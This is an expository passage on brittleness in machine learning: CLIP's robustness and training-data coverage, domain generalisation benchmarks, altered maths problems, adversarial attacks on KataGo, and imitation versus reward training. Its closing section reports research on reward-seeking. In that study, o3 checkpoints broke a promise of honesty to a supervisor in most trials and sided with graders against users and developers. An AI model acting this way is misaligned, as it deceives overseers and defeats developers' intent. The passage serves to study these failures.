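Most of the models discussed so far learned from one labelled dataset. In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images from the web to match each image with its caption. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the categories.

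Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, the replacement test set in the third row of the first table. CLIP lost 6, as Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. CLIP also lost less on sketches, art and photographs with unusual backgrounds.

A smaller loss could simply reflect a different starting point, because the line itself predicts different losses at different accuracies. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had therefore introduced effective robustness, which measures how far a model lies above the line:

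ρ(f) = new accuracy of f − β(old accuracy of f).

Here β is the line fitted to ordinary models. If ordinary models with 75% accuracy on ImageNet get 63% on the new test, a model with 75% on ImageNet and 69% on the new test has an effective robustness of 6 points. In the models that Taori and colleagues tested in 2020, before CLIP, most techniques meant to improve robustness produced no effective robustness. The main exceptions at high accuracy were models trained on much more data, though some of these also had none.

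CLIP's advantage shrinks when the model is adapted to ImageNet. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal features using ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 percentage points, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly and the effective robustness almost vanished. Part of that robustness survived when the classifier was fitted with only a few labelled examples per category. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports a milder loss for later open versions, which kept significant robustness after further training on ImageNet.

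So the same network can be more or less robust depending on how closely its last stage fits one data source. A lack of suitable features does not easily explain this difference, since the features did not change when Radford and colleagues fitted their classifier. The difference suggests that a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels relies on clues that are especially useful in ImageNet.

### Captions, quantity or variety?

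CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of its robustness: the amount of training data, the mix of images in it, the captions, the use of phrases at test time and the matching task.

To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They then trained one model to match these images with their texts and another to predict the usual ImageNet labels. Both models fell on roughly the same line when accuracy on shifted data was plotted against accuracy on the original test data. Starting with the trained text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP raised accuracy but didn't add effective robustness.

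They also tried the reverse, keeping varied images and removing most of the language. They trained a network on only the images from a collection of 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. They then taught it ImageNet's categories using the 11% of the images whose title or description contained exactly one category name. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. The two models also had similar effective robustness.

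The other candidates explained CLIP's robustness no better. More than a hundred combinations of phrases and category names changed CLIP's accuracy but gave no genuine gain in robustness. Models trained on ImageNet by several methods with training tasks like CLIP's had little or no effective robustness. Earlier work had shown that training on a random part of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy without moving it off the line. Fang and colleagues conclude that the mix of training images accounts for almost all of CLIP's robustness.

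This agrees with the experiments on phrases and image features in the previous section, where variety helped more than quantity. The measure has a weakness, however. If a network was trained on Flickr photographs and not on ImageNet, its ImageNet score already measures performance under a shift. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) shows that comparisons between ImageNet models and Flickr models can lead to contradictory conclusions depending on which source supplies the ordinary test. It proposes using test sets from both sources together. The comparison of captions with labels avoids this problem because both models were trained on the same images.

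### Removing lookalikes, then whole styles

Variety in the training data could help in two ways. A model that sees many kinds of image may learn rules that hold for all of them and for new kinds too. Or the training data may already include the kinds of image used in the test, so the test isn't a shift for that model. Web collections contain many sketches and paintings, which are rare in ImageNet.

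Exact copies of test images in CLIP's training data explain little of its accuracy. Radford and colleagues checked 35 test datasets for overlap with the training data. The median overlap was 2.2%, and the largest estimated gain in accuracy from overlap on any dataset was 0.6 percentage points.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, also removed near matches. They used about 200 million images from LAION, a public web collection, and a test set of black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's categories. For each sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training data and deleted every LAION image that was even more similar to the sketch. This removed 8.3 million images and left the LAION data no more similar to the test sketches than ImageNet was.

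A CLIP model trained on the remaining images classified 44.8% of the sketches correctly, compared with 50.2% for one trained before the deletion. An ImageNet model with the same accuracy on ordinary images would get about 14%. Close lookalikes therefore account for only a small part of CLIP's advantage. This seemed to favour the view that CLIP had learned general features.

But the deletion had removed only sketches that resembled the test sketches. If a test image showed a sketched dog, sketched cats could stay. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, later estimated that at least 11 million sketches, paintings and similar images had remained. This time they set out to remove all such images. People labelled 19,000 web images as natural, as renditions (sketches, paintings and graphics with simplified textures) or as ambiguous. A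 classifier trained on these labels then picked out 57 million images that were almost certainly natural and 16 million almost certainly renditions. They also used it to clean the test sets, several of which contained images of the wrong kind.

They trained the same CLIP network on 57 million images each time, changing only the mix:

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
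|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images barely changed. The drop was about the same whether models trained on 4 million or 57 million natural images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that large web datasets create an illusion of robustness to new styles.

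This is the strongest evidence here that CLIP's robustness comes from coverage, that is, from training data that already include the cases in the test. Radford and colleagues report a smaller finding that also supports this. CLIP read printed text well but recognised only 88% of handwritten digits in a standard test, fewer than a simple statistical model applied to the raw pixels. Its training data contained almost no images resembling those digits. Radford and colleagues write that CLIP "does little to address the underlying problem of brittle generalization" and instead avoids it by training on so much data that everything might be familiar.

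Coverage doesn't explain everything, however. The network trained only on natural images still got 17.8% of renditions right, far more than guessing among hundreds of categories would. Networks that had trained on more natural images also needed to train on far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them, so some of what they learned from photographs carried over. The 2023 result also fits this. A network that has seen sketched cats and photographed dogs can apparently often recognise a sketched dog, perhaps because it combines style and content instead of storing each pairing. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggested this explanation but did not test it.

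The networks seem to learn rules that work across combinations of familiar parts, but they do much worse when one of the parts is new. Of the four explanations of brittleness, the missing style mostly fits the one about absent or rare cases, because adding more of the same data hardly helped, while including a moderate share of the failing cases did. Mayilvahanan and colleagues got the best overall results with one to three natural images for every rendition.

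### Methods designed to find stable rules

Developers could try to make training favour rules that hold everywhere, instead of covering every case. Many methods try to do this by comparing several training environments to find what stays the same. One is invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues tested on the coloured digits. The field that develops these methods is called domain generalisation.

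Two of that method's inventors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), carried out the best-known check in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They noticed that published comparisons used different datasets, architectures and ways of choosing settings. How settings are chosen matters a great deal, because a method may have a penalty whose strength someone has to pick, and picking the value that does best on the test environment uses information that a developer wouldn't have. They argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

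DomainBed is a common test with seven datasets, nine methods and three rules for choosing settings. Ordinary training, which pools all the environments and minimises the average error, did as well as the best specialised methods when implemented carefully. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) counts 14 methods in DomainBed and takes its lesson to be that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation.

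#### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

No specialised method has since reliably replaced ordinary training. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that, according to several studies, none consistently beats it on DomainBed or on WILDS, a collection of ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice. Scores have risen a lot, but recent methods start from networks pretrained on web data. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, presented in 2025, examines whether the methods have improved or only the pretraining has. Given what Mayilvahanan and colleagues found about styles in web data, some of the gain may come from pretraining data that already includes the test styles.

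Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of these benchmarks contain no shift strong enough to make shortcuts harmful. The coloured digits show how a weak shift can favour a shortcut. The digit predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in both training and test, and colour did better than that in training. If colour were still right 80% of the time in the test, a model that relied on colour would be more accurate on both sets than one that relied on the digit. Ordinary training would look best, and shifted accuracy would rise with ordinary accuracy. Relying on the digit gives higher test accuracy only when colour is right less than 75% of the time, as in the original test.

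Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on a shortcut, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still showed accuracy on the line. If they are right, ordinary training may have succeeded on DomainBed without finding the right rules, and the specialised methods may have failed there even if looking for stable rules is worthwhile. They recommend building tests from abrupt real-world events, such as a pandemic.

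Results on data with strong shortcuts are consistent with this. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested methods that may also use a few unlabelled images from the new environment. Some well-known methods did worse than ordinary training. They train the network to represent images from different environments similarly, which can lead it to match backgrounds or colours instead of the objects. The paper's own method, which trains the network for a range of possible test distributions, beat ordinary training by 38.9 percentage points on birds with misleading backgrounds and 49.5 on faces, but by only 6.6 on coloured digits.

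Ordinary training is therefore easy to beat by a wide margin on some datasets chosen for their shortcuts, but hard to beat on the usual collections of natural shifts. However, the winning method had information about the new environment that DomainBed's methods don't get, and its developers reported the gains themselves. A fair comparison would test every method on shifts known to break a shortcut, with the same information and the same effort spent choosing settings.

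### Altered problems for language models

Salaudeen and colleagues also found hidden groups in text. Their models for toxic comments ranged from BERT to GPT-2, early language models pretrained only by prediction. On nearly half of the shifted comments, the models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. These models had little of the ability people now use language models for, such as solving a problem step by step.

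To test whether a model has learned the right rule, researchers usually change the problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned school maths problems from a popular benchmark into templates with replaceable names and numbers. A model that has learned the rule should do equally well on every version. Accuracy fell for all the models tested when only the numbers changed. Another version added a clause that sounded relevant but made no difference to the answer, and accuracy fell by up to 65%.

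In an invented example, a shop has 12 pens and buys 8 more, 5 of which are slightly scratched. The clause about scratches doesn't change the total of 20, but a model may subtract the scratched pens and answer 15.

The two kinds of change probably reveal different weaknesses. The original problems had been on the web for years, so models may have seen them with their answers. A drop in score when the numbers change could then mean that the original scores were too high because the training data covered those problems. Some numbers also make the arithmetic harder. In Barman and colleagues' more recent tests, Qwen3-32B usually wrote the right formula but often miscalculated when the numbers were extreme.

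The errors caused by the irrelevant clause look more like the result of training data that barely distinguishes between two rules. School problems rarely contain a number that the solution doesn't need, so "use every number" fits them about as well as "work out which numbers matter". If that is the cause, training on a modest number of problems with unnecessary details should fix most of these errors, and the improvement should carry over to other kinds of unnecessary detail.

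Neither *GSM-Symbolic* nor Barman and colleagues' tests covered the leading models of late 2026, which are far better at mathematics, so the 2024 figures are out of date. The strongest models in both had also gone through post-training. To separate its effects from those of pretraining, an experiment could give the same altered problems to one model at the end of pretraining and again after post-training, with a few worked examples in the prompt to help the pretrained version follow the task. If the post-trained version solved more problems but both versions lost the same share of their accuracy when an irrelevant clause was added, post-training would not have made the model less brittle.

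## Whether training by reward or experiment removes the brittleness

If prediction training is what makes models brittle, systems that learn in other ways should largely avoid the problem. Programs that play the board game Go are a good comparison because they are trained to win and learn from the results of moves they chose themselves. The best ones also play far better than any human.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

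In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search uses both to look ahead. Training adjusts the network to match the moves the search rated highest and the actual result of the game. The network still learns by prediction, but it predicts the moves and results of its own games, which it plays to win.

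Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. An early version, with 0.13% as much training as KataGo had received, won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network playing without search. It led KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go.

Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing in such positions and trained a new adversary, which used a different trick. It lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. This adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. It won 95.7% when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It also won 72% of games against the unpatched KataGo searching ten million steps per move.

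The adversaries lose to amateurs. Human experts have learned the ring trick and can use it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. The programs' failure is brittleness in the sense used so far, because the rules of Go and the right replies had not changed.

An adversary is a harsher test than most distribution shifts. KataGo rarely encounters such rings in self-play, so misjudging them barely affects its average results. The adversary makes them appear in almost every game, like a rare source in Li and Teng's analysis that becomes common.

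### Attempts to repair the programs

KataGo's developers responded by starting some of its practice games from positions with rings. These games made up 0.08% of the total from December 2022 and later a few tenths of a percent. The retrained program defended well against the original adversary. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this repair and two others would hold up against newly trained adversaries.

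| Repair | Search steps per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, version of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from ring positions, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer in place of a convolutional network | 65,536 | 78% |

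In the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained an attacker to beat the latest defender and a defender to beat the latest attacker. The final defender could beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. But a separately trained attacker found another version of the ring trick with less than 5% as much training as the defender. The defence did make attacks harder, since that attacker won only 4% of games when the defender searched 4,096 steps per move.

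Almost all the successful attacks used rings, which differed in size and in the stones inside them. People hardly notice these differences, and a novice can learn to defend against the trick from a short explanation. One new attack, which didn't use a ring, got the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and won 91% of games at 512 steps per move.

Training on the failing cases therefore fixed those cases but not others close to them. In the comparison of four explanations for brittleness, that pattern pointed to an unsuitable architecture. KataGo's main developer had also suspected that convolutional networks judge a group's safety from local patterns that don't extend to large rings. But the same trick also worked against the Transformer. According to Tseng and colleagues, *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that a network combining both designs was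 more robust but still vulnerable.

Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play causes the brittleness. A program that only plays an opponent with its own strength and habits gains little by exploring positions that both sides misjudge. If the researchers are right, a learner needs to be able to experiment and to choose experiments that would expose its mistakes. A direct test of prediction's role would be to attack, with the same effort, a network trained only to predict human players' moves.

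### Imitation and reward in language models

For language models, researchers can make a closer comparison by training copies of one model in two ways. Imitation, usually called supervised fine-tuning, reduces the model's log loss on worked answers. This is the pretraining objective applied to a small, selected dataset. In reward training, the model generates its own answers, and those that a checker accepts are made more likely.

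*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on tasks whose rules changed after training. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. Under the rules given in the prompt, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gave directions such as "north" in training and had to switch to "left" and "right" in the test. Both tasks also had a version with images.

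| Task under the changed rule | Before | After imitation | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The figures for the card game are shares of games solved, and those for navigation are shares of correct steps. Imitation made the model worse in every case, while reward training made it better, though only slightly in the card game. Reward training still depended on imitation, because it started from a model that had already learned the answer format that way.

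The rules "a king counts as 10" and "a king counts as whatever the prompt says" give the same answers throughout training, so they have the same loss under imitation and earn the same reward. The checker therefore can't have taught the model to read the prompt. More likely, the original model already tended to follow the prompt, and reward training, which reinforces answers the model itself produced, disturbed this habit less than imitation did.

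If a model is brittle because two rules fit its training examples equally well, more varied examples should fix the problem without any reward. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, 2025) reports this result for models trained by imitation, which followed new instructions well when the instructions varied during training. Adding written-out reasoning to the examples also helped them with harder problems, such as larger puzzle grids. With both changes, imitation matched or beat reward training on the tasks tested.

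#### How much data each method gets

The usual comparison between reward training and imitation also gives reward training more data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, 2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics and then tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reward training raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Imitation did worse when it used one correct solution per problem, but reward training had used eight attempts per problem.

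Hou and colleagues therefore trained a model by imitation on as many solutions as reward training had used, about 138,000. Around 98,000 of these had wrong final answers, though many probably contained useful steps. The imitation-trained model now did about as well as the reward-trained model on the other tasks. It did better when 90% of the solutions came from the reward-trained model and 10% from a stronger model, Qwen3-14B.

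Larger sets of solutions also contained more of the rare methods, and Hou and colleagues think these methods account for much of the improvement. That fits the earlier experiments in which varied data favoured general rules. But most of the solutions in the best dataset came from a model that had learned by reward. The experiment therefore shows that prediction training can pass on what a model discovered through reward training, but not that a model could discover it through prediction training alone.

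Some of the low scores after imitation training may also be due to answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the original model scored 9.2% and the reward-trained model 45.7%, while a model that imitated one Qwen3-14B solution per problem scored 1.1%. Guessing would score higher, so the model was probably giving answers in a form the scoring program couldn't read. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) attributes a similar collapse to format. In that paper, a model got worse at unfamiliar tasks after all three training recipes that included imitation and improved after all three that used only reward.

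The studies' conditions differ too much to justify a general ranking of the methods. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that the examples Chu and colleagues used for imitation contained no long written reasoning, and that many other comparisons used small or old models.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

Reward training could teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before, or it could make the model choose good solutions that prediction training had already made possible. In the second case, prediction training would account for much of what reward-trained models can do.

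Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128.

The reward-trained models did better with one attempt at each problem. But with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models overtook them in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its reward-trained version. Reward training had made some solutions much more likely and others so rare that they no longer appeared.

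With so many attempts, a model might reach some right answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it had solved from a set of school mathematics problems. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They also found that the original models assigned a reasonable probability to the solutions the reward-trained models produced. By contrast, training models to imitate a stronger model did let them solve new problems.

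#### When reward training goes further

Nobody knows exactly what was in those models' pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, removed this uncertainty by training small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. The pretraining problems needed 2 to 10 operations. They then trained the models by reward on problems of different lengths and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

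On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reward training improved the first attempt but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But reward training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the models could already solve occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems of 15 to 20 operations. Before this training, the models had almost never solved the longest problems. Training on problems that were far too hard helped much less.

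Reward training also depended on pretraining when the same arithmetic appeared in a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. It failed to carry the skill over when simple problems in the new setting had made up at most 0.1% of the pretraining data, but succeeded when they had made up 1%.

The way reward training works explains why it needs this starting point. In GRPO, a widely used method, a model makes a group of attempts at a problem, often eight. Each attempt i receives the score

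Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards),

where rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If one of eight attempts succeeds, its score is about 2.6, the others get −0.4, and training makes the successful text more likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and there is nothing to reinforce. A solution that the model finds once in a thousand attempts appears in fewer than 1% of such groups.

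Reward training may fail even when a model knows every part of a solution. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) found that small models could carry out every step reliably and still learn nothing from reward, because they never produced a complete solution during training. After a modest number of examples that combined steps, reward training worked well. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports the same pattern. Models that had seen two-part problems learned to solve problems with three to five parts, while models that had practised the parts only separately did not improve.

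An earlier experiment by Yuan and colleagues found that reward can teach a model to combine functions it knows only separately. The results need not conflict if their models produced correct combinations by chance often enough to learn from them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) applies the same principle as a remedy by having a teacher model help with problems slightly too hard for the learner before reward training begins. This improved success both on the first attempt and within 256 attempts (pass@256).

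#### Agents that look things up

A model that can search gets new evidence while it works. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained agents on questions for which one search depends on the result of another, such as the nationality of a film's director. With 64 attempts at each question, the original model solved 77 of 100, the version trained by imitation solved 73, and the version trained by reward solved 81.

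Zhai and colleagues conclude that reward training expanded what the agent could do, but the evidence is thin. The reward-trained agent gained five questions and lost one, a split that could easily arise by chance. On mathematics problems outside its training, it gained three and lost three. The contrast with imitation is clearer, since the reward-trained agent could solve nine questions that the imitator could not, while the imitator could solve only one that the reward-trained agent could not. But the imitator learned from 200 expert examples, while the reward-trained agent made about 16,000 attempts in training, a kind of mismatch that Hou and colleagues criticise.

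### Inferring the rules of unfamiliar games

These experiments mostly used small models. The ARC-AGI tests are more informative about the strongest systems because the solver has to work out unstated rules. In ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, which may reflect little more than lucky guesses. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, put the best commercial model at 37.6% in December 2025. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

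ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does and what the goal is. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with how many people need, so trying everything at random earns a low score (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

| Model | Date | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring 2026 | Under 1% | Not reported |
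| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | About three times its official score |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The spring scores come from The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and its improvement from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the 100% score and notes that it required the adapted setup. Mowshowitz quotes the 70.3% figure from ARC Prize.

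In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup even with its reasoning setting at "none", far above its best score in the standard setup. Much of the remaining difficulty in the standard setup seems to lie in keeping track of what the model has found out rather than in working out the rules.

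GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. It wrote compact notes listing objects, their positions and the effect of each control. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, added rules for combat and then for moving guards, and checked the program's predictions against what happened in the game.

This refutes the claim that such systems can't infer rules that nobody taught them. Thomas argued that training never adds to the hypotheses a model can represent. Even if he is right, those hypotheses evidently include the rules of unfamiliar games, and the model can find them with fewer experiments than most people need. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of systems built only on neural networks, accepted in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model builds symbolic world models, but called their robustness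 the key open question. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals. On Epoch AI's research tasks, which have neither, GPT-6.2 Astra still fell short of the standard for employees.

The scores don't isolate the effect of prediction, however. The models went through pretraining, imitation and reward training, and they can experiment during the test. Any of these could have produced the improvement. Reward training may have taught them to explore, but imitation could have too, since Lampinen and colleagues' agents learned to experiment by imitation alone. Running the same games with versions of one model saved after each stage would show where the ability came from.

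### Learning to please the grader

Training by reward also produces shortcuts. In one well-known case, an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training. It learned to run to the right, and ignored the coin when researchers moved it. As with the stars and moons, two rules had earned the same score in training, here running right and going to the coin.

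Language models can learn a more general shortcut, which is to work out what the grader will accept and produce that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that does what they want.

To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs about its grader by training two copies on invented documents written in the style of pretraining text. One copy's documents described company leaders who prefer honesty and a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost, and the other's reversed these preferences. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise the test and give the answer it expects evaluators to want.

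They applied the method to versions of o3 saved at different points in a reward-training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor it would be honest and could finish its work only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
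| Earlier in reward training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reward training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The documents made the late version honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. They did not teach it to cheat, because it already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of them.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in 14 coding tests, where the invented preferences concerned harmless matters such as quotation mark style. As training went on, the model sided more with the grader against users and developers. Its choices changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between users and developers, so it wasn't just becoming more responsive to documents in general. In another model, training that specifically rewarded cheating on tests raised the average effect of beliefs about the grader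 from 33 to 86 points.

OpenAI did not release these versions of o3, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. But in these tests a shortcut became stronger as training continued, in a system whose training went well beyond prediction. The shortcut could cause failures wherever the grader is absent or mistaken, even though the developers still want the same behavior.

Varied training data helped against many of the shortcuts models learn from prediction, but reward-seeking, or trying to please the grader, works in every environment that has a grader. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) gives a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reward training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

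For example, suppose developers run 100,000 training attempts. If all the attempts use one environment, the model can practise a trick that works only there in every attempt. If they are spread evenly over 1,000 environments, the model can practise each local trick in only 100 attempts, but the habit of working out what the grader wants can still earn reward in all 100,000. The intended strategy, doing what the user asked, benefits from variety in the same way, so variety alone doesn't favour it over working out what the grader wants, or the reverse.

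Adding examples on which the two strategies give different results may not break this tie either. As Højmark and colleagues explain, a model that correctly predicts the grader's judgement earns full reward on every example the developers could add.
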